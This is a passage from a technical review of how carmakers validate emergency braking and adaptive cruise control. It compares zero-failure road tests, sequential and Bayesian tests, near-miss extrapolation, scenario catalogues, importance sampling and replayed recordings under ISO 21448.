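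Betschinske and colleagues accept these points but rate the split as one of the more usable ways to shorten a test, if the maker checks and documents the assumptions. They add that the formula ignores the uncertainty of each probability, and the effect can be large. If 6 of 30 drivers in a simulator fail to avoid the car ahead, the best estimate of uncontrollability is 20%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 36%. Using the upper limit raises the 95% target from 257,000 to 459,000 km. Even then, the combined result is guaranteed only 90% confidence, because the simulator experiment and the road test can each be wrong with a probability of up to 5%.

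### The route

ISO 21448 requires the tests to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, including those nobody has identified yet, but the maker designs the route and argues that it meets this requirement. The standard also lets makers leave out conditions in which the system is inactive, or choose routes based on how critical their traffic is. Leaving out inactive driving is harmless if the benchmark leaves it out too. Choosing routes with more critical traffic makes the test harder, but the result must then be corrected to give the rate for ordinary driving.

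A route can also make the test much too easy. Suppose that a brake activates falsely only in cities, that customers drive 40% of their distance there, and that its overall rate is exactly at the limit of one false braking per 2.86 million km. If a tenth of the test distance is in cities, the full 8.57 million km will produce 0.75 false brakings on average instead of 3. The brake will then pass 47% of the time, although the maker calculated the distance for 95% confidence, and no step of the calculation would reveal the error.

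Makers can reduce this risk by dividing the criterion among scenario classes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how each class then gets its own validation target for simulation, track or road testing. This protects against a test route with too few city kilometres, but the maker must still define the classes and decide how much of the accepted harm each may cause.

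### How much risk is tolerable

The benchmark depends on a more basic choice of rationale for accepting any risk. ISO lists several rationales and leaves the manufacturer to choose one or justify another.

A **positive risk balance** means that a system prevents more harm than it causes. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the braking example this way, although the annex does not name a rationale. The criterion suits emergency braking because the system can both prevent and cause rear-end collisions. But the people who benefit are not always the people harmed. A driver who follows at a proper distance and is briefly distracted may hit a car that braked for nothing. The comparison also depends on which human drivers the manufacturer chooses as a benchmark. Sober drivers would be a stricter benchmark than national statistics, which include drunk drivers. NHTSA attributes 30% of American road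 deaths in 2024 to crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver.

**Minimum endogenous mortality** starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of older children. Railway engineers developed the rule. They put this rate at about 2 in 10,000 a year and let a technical system add at most a twentieth of it, or one death per 100,000 people a year. For somebody who drives 15,000 km a year, this means one death per 1.5 billion km. The fatal rear-end benchmark happens to be similar, at one per 2.04 billion km. However, the rule applies to the whole system, and a car has many functions that could kill. If the maker gives the emergency brake a tenth of the allowance, its limit is one death per 15 billion km. American road traffic kills more than ten times as many people as the rule would allow, so a car that met the rule would be much safer than the traffic around it.

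The rule known by its French initials **GAMAB** ("overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use. For an emergency brake, the comparison could be the previous model. This benchmark is very relevant if the maker has recorded false activations in customers' cars, and strict if the old brake was good. If the previous model had one false braking per 10 million km, the new one would need 30 million test kilometres without a false braking to meet the benchmark at 95% confidence. A maker whose previous brake was poor has an easier target, and a new company has no previous model to use.

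Unlike the others, the principle that risk should be **as low as reasonably practicable** requires the maker to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve. A test distance cannot show that the maker has done this, because an emergency braking system may be far better than human drivers and still have a cheap improvement available.

These rationales can lead to limits that differ by orders of magnitude for the same brake, and none is wrong under the standard. Two makers can follow the ISO 21448 example, with one publishing a distance of 100,000 km and the other 30 million km. Neither figure means much unless the maker also publishes the benchmark, the confidence level and the three probabilities.

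### From level 2 to level 3

Under the same formula, test distance becomes a bigger problem when the driver stops supervising. The driver of a level 2 car is expected to catch the system's errors, so the manufacturer can argue for a low probability that an error will be uncontrollable. If drivers fail to correct one dangerous error in 100, the system is allowed to make 100 times as many as it could without them. If they become used to the system and miss five in 100, the rate of harm is five times what the manufacturer calculated, and the test would not have detected the increase.

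At level 3 no driver is watching for errors, so the factor of 100 no longer applies. The accepted rate of dangerous errors is then 100 times lower and the zero-failure distance 100 times longer. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, ISO's technical specification for the safety of automated driving, nevertheless suggested that a "similar amount of real-world test driving" as for current level 2 systems seemed appropriate for level 3. Betschinske and colleagues quote this draft, and the published specification may differ. Citing earlier studies, they add that a target derived for higher automation levels in the same way as for level 2 would not be feasible. Equal road distances can make sense only if the maker proves most of the additional safety by other means, such as simulation and track tests, and uses road driving mainly to look for situations those methods missed.

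## Statistical methods that shorten the test distance

The zero-failure test in the ISO 21448 example can take millions of kilometres, partly because it uses only the distance and the absence of events from everything the car records. Some researchers therefore propose stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear. Others use knowledge from outside the test or data on near misses.

A statistical method is an improvement only if it shortens the test by making better use of information. Several published methods instead shorten it by raising the chance of passing an unsafe system. A useful check on any method is therefore how often it passes a system exactly at the safety limit.

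### Sequential tests

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, an alternative to fixed-length tests. The tester compares two hypotheses as the data come in and stops when the evidence for one over the other is strong enough. Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri (2024), in *A Method for Determining Mileage Accumulation for Robustness Validation*, proposed using this test to set the mileage for assistance features such as adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

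Let the limit again be one event per million kilometres. The tester also needs an alternative, a specific better rate, here one event per two million kilometres. The chance of k events in d million kilometres is exp(−d)·d^k/k! at the limit and exp(−d/2)·(d/2)^k/k! at the alternative. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the likelihood ratio

exp(d/2)/2^k,

which measures how much better the alternative explains the record. It grows with every kilometre driven without an event and halves with each event.

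Wald's rule is to accept the system once this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the chance of passing a system at the limit and β the chance of failing one at the alternative. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the ratio has to reach 16. Taking logarithms gives d/2 − k·ln 2 ≥ ln 16, and so

d ≥ 5.55 + 1.39·k.

The system fails if the ratio drops to β/(1 − α), or 0.21, which happens when d ≤ 1.39·k − 3.12. Two events are never enough for that, but a third event within the first 1.04 million km is. While the record lies between the two lines, the cars keep driving. (Wald's lines are approximations, so the true error rates differ slightly from 5% and 20%.)

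In the sequential test, a system with no events must drive 5.55 million km to pass, almost twice the 3.00 million km of the fixed test that allows no events. But a system twice as good as the limit passes about 80% of the time instead of 22%. The sequential test of such a system takes 12 to 14 million km on average, compared with 19.4 million for a fixed test with the same chance of passing. A system ten times better than the limit almost always passes, after an average of 6.4 million km.

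The saving disappears if the tester insists on a short clean record. With the same alternative, the sequential test can end before 3 million clean kilometres only if β is above about 78%. A system twice as good as the limit then passes no more than 22% of the time, just as in the fixed test. Betschinske and colleagues calculated that, for a record with one event at 99% confidence, a sequential test can end before the zero-failure distance only if its chance of failing a good system is above roughly 92%. They think the main advantage of a sequential test is that the tester may look at the results at any time and carry on after an event without starting again.

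The tester chooses the alternative hypothesis, and this choice has a large effect on the test distance. If the alternative is only 1.25 times better than the limit, a test without events must cover 13.9 million km. If it is ten times better, 3.08 million km are enough, but each event then adds 2.56 million km, compared with 1.39 million km for an alternative twice as good as the limit.

This freedom is the weak point of the proposal by Almasri and colleagues. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the proposal took the acceptable distance between events as one hypothesis and used a confidence interval to derive the other, which was a shorter distance and therefore *worse* than the limit. Betschinske and colleagues knew of no justification for this choice. The test then shows whether a system is more likely to be barely acceptable or clearly bad, and a system somewhat worse than the limit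 looks more like a barely acceptable one.

Suppose the error rates stay the same but the alternative is two events per million kilometres, twice the limit. The tester then accepts the system after 2.77 million km without events, plus 0.69 million km per event, which is less than the fixed test requires for any number of events. But the 5% error rate now applies only to systems at least twice as bad as the limit. A system exactly at the limit passes about 80% of the time, and one with 44% more events than allowed still passes more than a third of the time. To keep the usual guarantee, neither hypothesis can assume an event rate above the limit.

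### Bayesian tests and Jeffreys' prior

A Bayesian test like Littlewood and Wright's starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about the event rate before the drive. The car passes when the probability that the rate is below the limit r, updated with the results of the drive, reaches 95%. Littlewood and Wright use a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and it leads to the same test distance as the classical test, 3.00/r.

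Berk and colleagues, who worked on the reliability of car sensors, instead used a prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to very low rates. Half of its weight below the limit lies in the lowest quarter of that range, compared with a quarter for a flat prior. The probability that the rate is below r after a clean drive of distance d is then erf(√(r·d)), where erf is the error function, which is closely related to the normal distribution. This probability reaches 95% at a distance of 1.92/r, which is 36% shorter than with a flat prior.

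With events on the record, the arithmetic has a simple interpretation: Jeffreys' prior gives the same result as a flat prior would if somebody struck half an event from the list. The saving therefore shrinks as events accumulate. For a limit of one event per million kilometres and 95%, the distances in millions of kilometres are:

| Events | Flat prior | Jeffreys' prior | Sequential test (alternative twice as good) |
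|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 5.55 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.91 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 5.54 | 8.32 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.03 | 9.70 |

Jeffreys' prior shortens the test distance without any new evidence about the car. A system exactly at the limit has a 14.7% chance of completing 1.92 million km without an event and so passing the test. A classical tester could get the same shorter distance by lowering the confidence level from 95% to about 85%.

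Jeffreys' prior still has a good argument in its favor, because it gives consistent results whether the tester works with the event rate or the average distance between events. A flat prior does not, because treating all rates as equally likely does not treat all distances as equally likely. Neither prior is neutral in every sense. But for a regulator who wants to limit the chance that a bad system passes, the 14.7% pass rate is decisive against Jeffreys' prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test, and they recommend the flat prior.

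Experience with earlier models is a better reason to shorten the test, because it is real information. ISO 21448 mentions knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes as a way to reduce test driving. Suppose the previous model drove 2 million km without a false brake activation. If the maker starts from a flat prior and counts this distance in full, the new model has to drive only 1 million km without an event, or 2 million km if the maker counts each old kilometre as half.

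The result depends on how much credit the old kilometres get, and there is no standard method for deciding this. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can change its behaviour considerably. In the example with full credit, a new brake exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing its own 1 million km without an event, and so of passing. If the old record turns out to be irrelevant, perhaps because the new model has a different radar, the test provides no stronger evidence than that. A maker with a good case for some credit should publish both the weight it used and the result without any credit.

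### Splitting a rare failure into a trigger and a response

Some failures need a trigger. For example, a car can fail to brake for an obstacle only if there is one, so the rate of such collisions is the frequency of obstacles multiplied by the chance that the system misses one. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows how to test the two factors separately, and ISO 21448 adopted the method in an annex.

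Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a deliberately simple example in which a car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. Its sensors estimate the distance to the nearest object many times a second, and it brakes fully when an estimate falls below a set value. To avoid a collision, it needs at least one good estimate while there is still room to stop. Because consecutive estimates may share the same error, they used only the most reliable single estimate's chance of failure instead of multiplying the chances for all of them. This gives an upper bound on the chance that every estimate fails, whatever the dependence between them.

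The target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. It is enough to show that fewer than one object appears per 100 km and that the system misses fewer than one object in 1,000, because 0.01 objects per km × 0.001 misses per object is one miss per 100,000 km.

The combined claim can be wrong only if at least one of the two results is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. The maker can therefore show each part at 97.5% confidence to reach 95% overall. If the two estimates are independent, the combined confidence is slightly higher, at 95.06%. The maker can also divide the 5% unequally, and should allow a smaller chance of error for the part that is easier to measure.

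To show with 97.5% confidence that the system misses fewer than one object in 1,000, it has to detect about 3,700 in a row. At one object per 100 km, that takes 370,000 km, whereas a direct test of the collision rate at 95% confidence takes only 300,000 km. The result is the same however often the objects appear. If they appear more often, the car meets more of them per kilometre, but the system is allowed to miss a smaller share, and the two effects cancel.

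Splitting therefore reduces the road distance needed only if some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. The frequency of objects depends on the road, so any car with a camera can measure it, and the result can be reused for the next model. Engineers can also place obstacles on a test track and collect several thousand approaches without driving hundreds of thousands of kilometres between them. These obstacles have to be as hard to detect as real ones and include cases such as a dark tyre on wet asphalt at night.

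The example also leaves out false braking. The car is alone on the road, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues could treat a car that brakes constantly as useless but safe. In traffic, false braking is the event that an emergency braking system must avoid.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and others applied the split to that case in 2024. An emergency brake activates falsely only after its software wrongly predicts a collision, and the decision logic filters out most of these false predictions. The rate of false activations is therefore the rate of false predictions multiplied by the share that leads to braking. The limit in the American example is one false activation per 2.86 million km. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, the system can meet that limit with one false prediction per 28,600 km, a rate that test cars can check in about 105,000 km at 97.5% confidence.

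Confirming the figure of one in 100 would take about 370 false predictions without a single braking. At one false prediction per 28,600 km, collecting them would take more than 10 million km, compared with 8.57 million km for the direct test at 95% confidence. Simulations in the 2024 paper also showed that the method needs additional samples, and the proposed solution is to run the new software on recordings from earlier cars. This works only if the new system makes the same kinds of false prediction on the old recordings as it does on the road. Nobody has yet shown how to establish that, and it is harder than for obstacles because false predictions depend on the system itself.

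### Redundant sensors

Testing redundant sensors separately can shorten the test much more, but only if their failures are close to independent. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses one object in 1,000, and the car misses an object only if both sensors do. If their failures are independent, the car misses one object in a million. The maker can show each sensor's rate with about 3,000 objects at 95% confidence, while a direct test of the pair would take 3 million. But heavy rain or an unusually shaped trailer can defeat a camera and a radar together. If only one in 100 of the first sensor's misses coincides with a miss by the second for a shared reason, the pair fails about ten times as often as independence would predict. Berk and colleagues derived requirements for individual sensors from a requirement for the whole perception system, and compared a model that assumes independent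 errors with one that allows for dependence. The extent of the dependence still has to be estimated from data, and joint failures are rare, so much of the original need for long tests remains. Betschinske and colleagues add that the method requires detailed knowledge of the system's architecture, and that building a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither economical nor desirable.

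### From near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory is a statistical method for estimating how often a quantity will pass a level it has not yet reached. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains it with sea walls. Engineers may have ten years of measurements for a wall that has to last a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest water levels and extend it. For a car, the water level corresponds to a threat measure, a number for how close the car is to a collision. The top of the wall corresponds to the value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable.

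One version of the method keeps only the peaks above a chosen threshold. The chance that such a peak exceeds the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. If ξ is positive, the curve has a long tail and any value is possible. If it is negative, the curve ends at a finite value and gives no chance at all to anything beyond it. The whole estimate of the collision rate can depend on the sign of this one number.

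Åsljung worked on this at Volvo Cars and later at Zenuity, with Jonas Nilsson and Jonas Fredriksson. They compared two threat measures for rear-end collisions. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both cars carry on as they are. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid the impact, divided by the hardest braking the car can do, which they assumed to be 9.82 m/s². At a brake threat number of 1, full braking only just avoids the collision.

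Time to collision and brake threat number can rate the same situation very differently. A car closing at 36 km/h on a car 20 m ahead that holds a constant speed has a time to collision of 2 seconds and needs 2.5 m/s² of braking, which is a brake threat number of 0.25. A car closing at 7 km/h on one 4 m ahead also has a time to collision of 2 seconds, but its brake threat number is 0.05 and its driver does not have to react urgently.

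*Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) used a limited part of a field test and found the brake threat number more robust. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* and a 2017 journal article, Åsljung and Fredriksson's *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, later reported on the larger test. Test drivers covered about 250,000 km in Europe, mainly in Germany and Sweden, without a collision. A radar and a camera measured the traffic ahead 40 times a second. The team kept peaks at least 30 seconds apart, about 130,000 of them for the brake threat number, and checked the most extreme ones on video.

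The reference was German statistics for 2014, when drivers covered 740 billion km and had 2.4 million accidents, of which almost 16% were rear-end collisions. If the driver's own car causes half of these, a driver causes one rear-end collision per 3.85 million km.

With a threshold of 0.26, the brake threat number gave an estimate of one collision per 5.7 million km, which is reasonably close. The estimate was one per 1.5 million km with a threshold of 0.206 and one per more than 10 billion km with 0.351, and the data gave some support to all three thresholds. For time to collision, the fitted curve had a negative shape parameter and ended before it reached an impact, so it predicted that these drivers would never have a rear-end collision.

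Åsljung stresses that the reference figure lies within the 90% confidence interval for every threshold, but this is a weak test because the intervals are wide. For the threshold of 0.351, the lower end was 2.8 million km and the best estimate was more than 3,000 times higher. The spread probably arises because drivers react more strongly when a situation becomes dangerous, so several of the most extreme peaks lie close together at around 0.55, and moderate and severe situations appear to follow different curves. Test drivers are also trained and rested, so a better result than the national average would not be surprising. The researchers can use crash statistics to judge which threshold gives a sensible answer for human drivers, but a maker with a new system has no such figure to compare with.

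The journal article reports that the method needed 45 times less driving than the zero-failure test. This figure comes from a threshold of 0.337, which left only 176 peaks and gave a lower limit of 3.74 million km for the distance between collisions at 95% confidence. A zero-failure test would need 11.2 million km to show the same. A threshold of 0.17 left 5,429 peaks and gave a lower limit of 1.22 million km, which a zero-failure test could show in about 3.7 million km. The saving then falls to a factor of 15, which would still be large if the extrapolation were reliable.

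An earlier study gives reason for caution. Jonasson and Rootzén (2013) used near misses from an American field study with 100 cars to estimate the rate of rear-end collisions. The data also contained real crashes, and the actual rate was 175 times the estimate. Most of the crashes happened in slow traffic and most of the near misses in fast traffic, and faulty radar data left only 29 usable near misses. The study also used time to collision, which Åsljung and Fredriksson consider a possible reason for the discrepancy.

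The method also captures only dangers that build up through near misses. Following too closely and inattention affect the threat measure, but a heart attack at the wheel probably does not. The project's final report, *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), lists further open questions. The studies covered only rear-end collisions, and all the cars had human drivers. Sensor errors also affect the threat measure, and their effect on the estimates is unknown. Level 2 systems add another difficulty, since a near miss ends when either the system or the driver brakes, and customers may brake later than test drivers.

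### Recent work with near misses

Morando (2025), in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, applied the theory to an assistance system, using a small public data set from a test track where cars followed one another in a line with and without adaptive cruise control. A rear-end crash with the system on was extremely unlikely in normal following, but still more likely than with the human drivers in the same experiment. Morando attributes this to the drivers being unusually cautious. The result shows how much a conclusion about safety depends on the comparison group, even when the statistics work as intended.

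In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues used the brake threat number on field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once, which leaves less to the analyst's judgment, and estimated the average distance or time between failures, with confidence intervals. A better selection rule can make the result reproducible, but it cannot show that the curve continues in the same way beyond the observed data.

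Extreme value theory can also be useful after a car goes on sale. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed monitoring a fleet for near misses so that the maker can react before crashes accumulate. In a simulated case, the risk from releasing an unsafe function was considerably lower with this method than with counting crashes. This use depends less on accurate extrapolation, because an unexpected rise in near misses is a warning even if the estimated crash rate is wrong.

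For an emergency brake, the dangerous event is usually a false activation rather than a collision with the car ahead. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters, 2024) therefore proposes a measure of how close the system came to intervening. Engineers judge whether the system assessed each situation correctly, then fit a curve to the measure's values from the situations the system got wrong. They extend the curve to the point at which the brake would have activated to estimate the false activation rate, even from a drive without any false activations.

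This method suits emergency braking because a long drive contains many weak false alarms for each false braking. Mercedes-Benz recorded thousands of distance warnings in 2 million km without a full braking. Any false warnings among them would have been evidence of how close the system came to braking falsely.

The proposal still relies on people or software to label situations as correct or incorrect, and those labels can be disputed. It also needs signals from inside the system, which a regulator or an independent tester may not have. Finally, it assumes that strong false alarms are more extreme versions of weak ones. If a reflection makes a stationary car appear suddenly at close range, the measure can jump from nothing to full braking with no near misses in between, and a curve fitted to the ordinary false alarms would miss such failures.

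### The 2025 review

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of shortening the road test, including simulation and scenario testing. They describe the ratings as their own subjective judgement. For the methods in this section they were:

| Method | Saving can be calculated | Result stays valid | Ready to apply | Works without access to the system's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | positive | neutral | positive | positive |
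| Bayesian test | positive | negative to positive | negative to positive | positive |
| Splitting the failure | positive | neutral to positive | neutral to positive | negative to positive |
| Redundant sensors | positive | neutral | positive | negative |
| Extreme value theory | positive | negative to positive | neutral | negative to positive |

Engineers can calculate how much test distance each method saves, but no method gets a fully positive rating for validity. The sequential test is the most complete mathematically, but it lacks guidance and worked examples for cars. Betschinske and colleagues consider splitting and extreme value theory particularly worth researching, because both examine what happens before a failure, so engineers learn something about the system even if the final estimate is poor.

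The review concludes that no single method can fully replace road driving, and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. It found hardly any detailed published examples of a complete calculation for a real system. The supplier Continental funded the review and employed two of its co-authors, and a company that has to pay for such tests has good reason to want shorter ones.

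## Replacing road kilometres with scenarios, simulation and replayed recordings

Sequential tests and near-miss statistics get more evidence from each kilometre, but test cars still have to drive those kilometres. Many engineers would rather replace road kilometres, because most of the driving repeats the same easy situations. American drivers covered about 850,000 km per police-reported crash in 2013. An average driver would need 38 years to drive that far, according to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016). The paper also cites an estimate that a field operational test, in which ordinary people drive equipped cars on public roads for a long period, costs at least $10 million.

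Distance is also a poor measure of variety. Two test fleets can each report a million kilometres even if one drove through forty cities and the other stayed on a single motorway.

Engineers can count scenarios instead of kilometres. A scenario is a short piece of traffic, such as a cut-in, in which another car moves into the gap ahead. Engineers first describe a type of scenario in words, then list its parameters, such as the gap and the two speeds, and finally give each parameter a value. They can run the resulting scenario on a test track or in a simulation as often as they like. Much of this work began with self-driving cars, because showing that they have a low death rate would take billions of kilometres, but it also applies to driver assistance.

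The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP already tests emergency brakes in a fixed set of scenarios. The results are repeatable, but Zhao and colleagues object that makers can tune a car to scenarios they know in advance, and that it is unclear how the results relate to real traffic. A maker who wants to replace road driving with scenario tests therefore has to show that the scenarios cover real traffic and how often each one occurs.

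### When the list of scenarios is complete

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the first task as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers to buy to fill an album. Each scenario recorded on the road is one sticker, and the album is full when every scenario type has been recorded.

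If a scenario type makes up a share p of all scenarios, a tester needs 3.00/p independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is the zero-failure formula, with the appearance of a scenario type in place of a crash or a false braking.

Hauer and colleagues start with the types found so far and their shares. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type with a share that the tester chooses, and simulate the collecting many times to find out how many samples it takes to see every type. In one example, 50,000 samples of motorway driving have produced 45 types. To have a 99% chance of seeing everything, including a hidden type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, the team needs 46,561 samples. It has enough and can stop. For a hidden type that makes up one in 100,000, the paper gives 512,982 samples, so the team has to carry on. (The formula gives about 460,500 in the second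 case. The known types are far too common to explain the difference, so the published figure is probably too high.)

The example assumes that only one type is missing. If ten types are missing, each with a share of one in 10,000, the chance that 50,000 samples contain all ten is 93%. An invented catalogue of city scenarios in the same paper contains fifteen types with shares between one and five in 10,000. It needs about 46,000 samples at 95%, compared with about 3,000 for the catalogues without such rare types.

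The number of samples needed to complete a catalogue also depends on how finely engineers divide traffic into types. A catalogue of 50 equally common types is complete with 95% probability after about 340 samples, while one of 5,000 needs about 57,000. A coarse catalogue fills up quickly because it puts different situations under one heading.

If every kilometre supplies one scenario, a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios takes 30,000 km to find with 95% probability, a distance any carmaker can drive. But the situations that make an emergency brake misfire can be much rarer. If a single type of situation causes all the false brakings and arises once per 2.86 million km (the limit in the American example), the cars have to drive 8.57 million km to find it with the same probability, which is exactly the zero-failure distance. The maker saves kilometres only because the catalogue can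 be reused after software updates and cars with other makers' brakes can help to fill it.

Hauer and colleagues caution that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains, however many samples it yields. Their calculation also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive samples from the same road are not. Three of the four catalogues in the experiments were invented. The method shows only whether the list of scenario types is complete, not how many variations of each type to test.

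### Random simulation of adaptive cruise control

One answer is to choose the variations at random and fix their number in advance. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2005) tried this on a simple model of adaptive cruise control in *Probabilistic Approach for Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. The car keeps 40 m behind the car ahead and may brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of full braking. A run succeeds if the car avoids a collision without help from its driver.

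They wanted to estimate the share of successes to within an error ε, with at most a chance δ of missing by more. The number of random runs that guarantees this is

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of 10 percentage points and a 10% chance of exceeding it, N is 150. For 3 points and 2%, N is 2,559, and for 0.1 points and 0.1%, it is 3.8 million. N does not depend on the number of parameters. By contrast, testing every combination of ten values for each of ten parameters takes 10 billion runs.

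In the first experiment, both cars drove at 108 km/h, 40 m apart, and the car ahead braked to a stop. Every deceleration between 0 and 10 m/s² was equally likely. The cruise control could cope with decelerations up to 3.015 m/s², so its true probability of coping was 30.15%. The researchers ran 500 batches of 100 simulations, and only 15 batches gave an estimate more than 10 percentage points off. The formula would have required 150 runs per batch for a much weaker guarantee.

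They then replaced the equal probabilities with a bell curve centred on zero, which roughly matched measurements from a field test, and the share of successes rose to 97.8%. Batches of 100 runs were now as accurate as the formula guarantees for batches of 2,559. Gietelink and colleagues conclude that the formula is too conservative because it doesn't use what engineers know about the system.

The rise from 30% to 98% matters as much as the saving in runs. The cruise control was the same in both experiments and only the assumed behaviour of the car ahead changed, so readers of such a percentage need to know where the assumed distribution came from.

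The small batches also worked because failures were common. Cruise control is a comfort system whose designers accept that the driver sometimes has to step in, so a success rate of about 95% was reasonable for motorways. If an emergency brake failed once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 100 would nearly always contain no failures. The estimated success rate of 100% would be well within 3 points of the truth but wouldn't show how often the brake fails. Gietelink and colleagues give another formula for the worst case, ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)). With δ and ε both set to 0.01, it gives 459 runs, after which a tester can be 99% confident that no more than one situation in 100 is worse than the worst one simulated. This is the zero-failure test with runs in place of kilometres. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million runs at 95% confidence.

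### Simulating mostly dangerous cut-ins

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic, then weighting each crash to correct for this. If a situation x has probability density f(x) in real traffic and f\*(x) in the simulation, each crash in that situation counts as f(x)/f\*(x) of a crash.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very close, and engineers make half of their simulated cut-ins very close. Each crash in a very close cut-in then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a crash. If 1,000 runs produce 100 such crashes, the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or one crash per 5,000 cut-ins. The estimate would be one in ten without this weighting, and if engineers didn't add extra close cut-ins, it would take about 500,000 runs to see 100 crashes.

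Gietelink and colleagues used the method to simulate hard braking more often. This reduced the variance of their estimate by a factor of 3.5, so 100 runs were about as precise as 350 ordinary ones. The gain is much larger for rare events. Zhao and colleagues had already tried accelerated testing on car following and estimated the real crash rate from the national crash database. In another paper, they introduced importance sampling and tuned the parameters of the accelerated tests by hand. For their 2016 paper on cut-ins, they wrote a procedure that finds a good distribution automatically. It simulates a few hundred lane changes, shifts the distribution towards those that ended badly, and repeats.

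Their data came from 98 cars in a large field test around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The cars recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles, and in about 174,000 of them the car behind was closing in. That is one closing cut-in per 12.3 km. The simulated car had adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake that imitated the one in a 2011 Volvo V60. The team estimated how often it would come too close to the other car (a conflict), hit it, or hit it hard enough to cause at least a moderate injury:

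| Event | Distance in the simulation | Ordinary driving for the same accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 26 km | 73,000 km | 2,800 |
| Crash | 6,500 km | 76 million km | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 4,100 km | 76 million km | 18,600 |

The accuracy is modest, within 20% of the estimate at 80% confidence. Importance sampling also accounts for only part of the speed-up. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the 12 km of uneventful driving between cut-ins, which any simulation that starts just before the cut-in would also do.

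The estimates also depend on a very simple model of traffic. The car that cuts in holds a constant speed, and the car behind it is given the exact gap and closing speed. Zhao and colleagues warn that their model of the emergency brake may not represent the real one well. The model also has no driver, so the results describe the system alone.

Test fleets might be able to do the same on real roads, by driving mostly where the system tends to fail and then reweighting the result. In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues looked for an example and found a proposal by Glauner and colleagues to plan routes through places where earlier drives had recorded interesting events, but no study that had calculated the saving. Three numbers describe the simulated cut-in, whereas a real route has bends, junctions, weather, traffic and much else, and the reweighting works only if the tester knows how common each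 combination is. A place can also look dangerous by coincidence. If a brake misfired at a junction because of rain, sending the cars back there in dry weather would be a waste.

### Replaying recorded drives

Carmakers have many recordings of real traffic from earlier test drives. They can feed the recorded sensor data into a new version of the software and count how often it would have braked. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice. If engineers have validated the replay and only the software has changed, the cars do not have to drive the whole distance again after every update.

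Testing with recorded driving is older than today's systems. Zhao and colleagues mention two studies that evaluated collision avoidance systems on excerpts from American field tests of cruise control and a road-departure warning. Woodrooffe and colleagues used recorded near misses to generate 1.5 million scenarios for testing collision warnings and automatic braking on heavy trucks.

Replay suits emergency braking well because the system has no influence on the car's path until it brakes, so the recording is correct up to that moment. It suits level 2 systems much less, because a new version that leaves a longer gap or drives further to the left would have recorded different images, and the drivers around it would have behaved differently. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to another vehicle. A more cautious version of the software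 never enters the gap, so the same situation no longer tests its lane changes.

To measure the false-braking rate of revised software, engineers need recordings they did not use during development. Suppose the old software braked falsely three times in 8.57 million km of recordings, and the engineers adjust it until the replay shows no false braking. The replay looks like a passed zero-failure test, but the engineers fitted the software to those same recordings.

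New sensors are the main obstacle to reusing recordings. A camera with a different resolution or a radar in a different position detects objects differently, and even the vibration of another car body can affect the measurements. The old recordings then no longer show what the new car would have detected, so the full road test must be repeated. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release in which a company advertised a way to convert old recordings into the data that new sensors would have produced. They found no details of how it works, and no validated method in the scientific literature. Recordings also become outdated as traffic changes.

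### From scenarios back to events per hour

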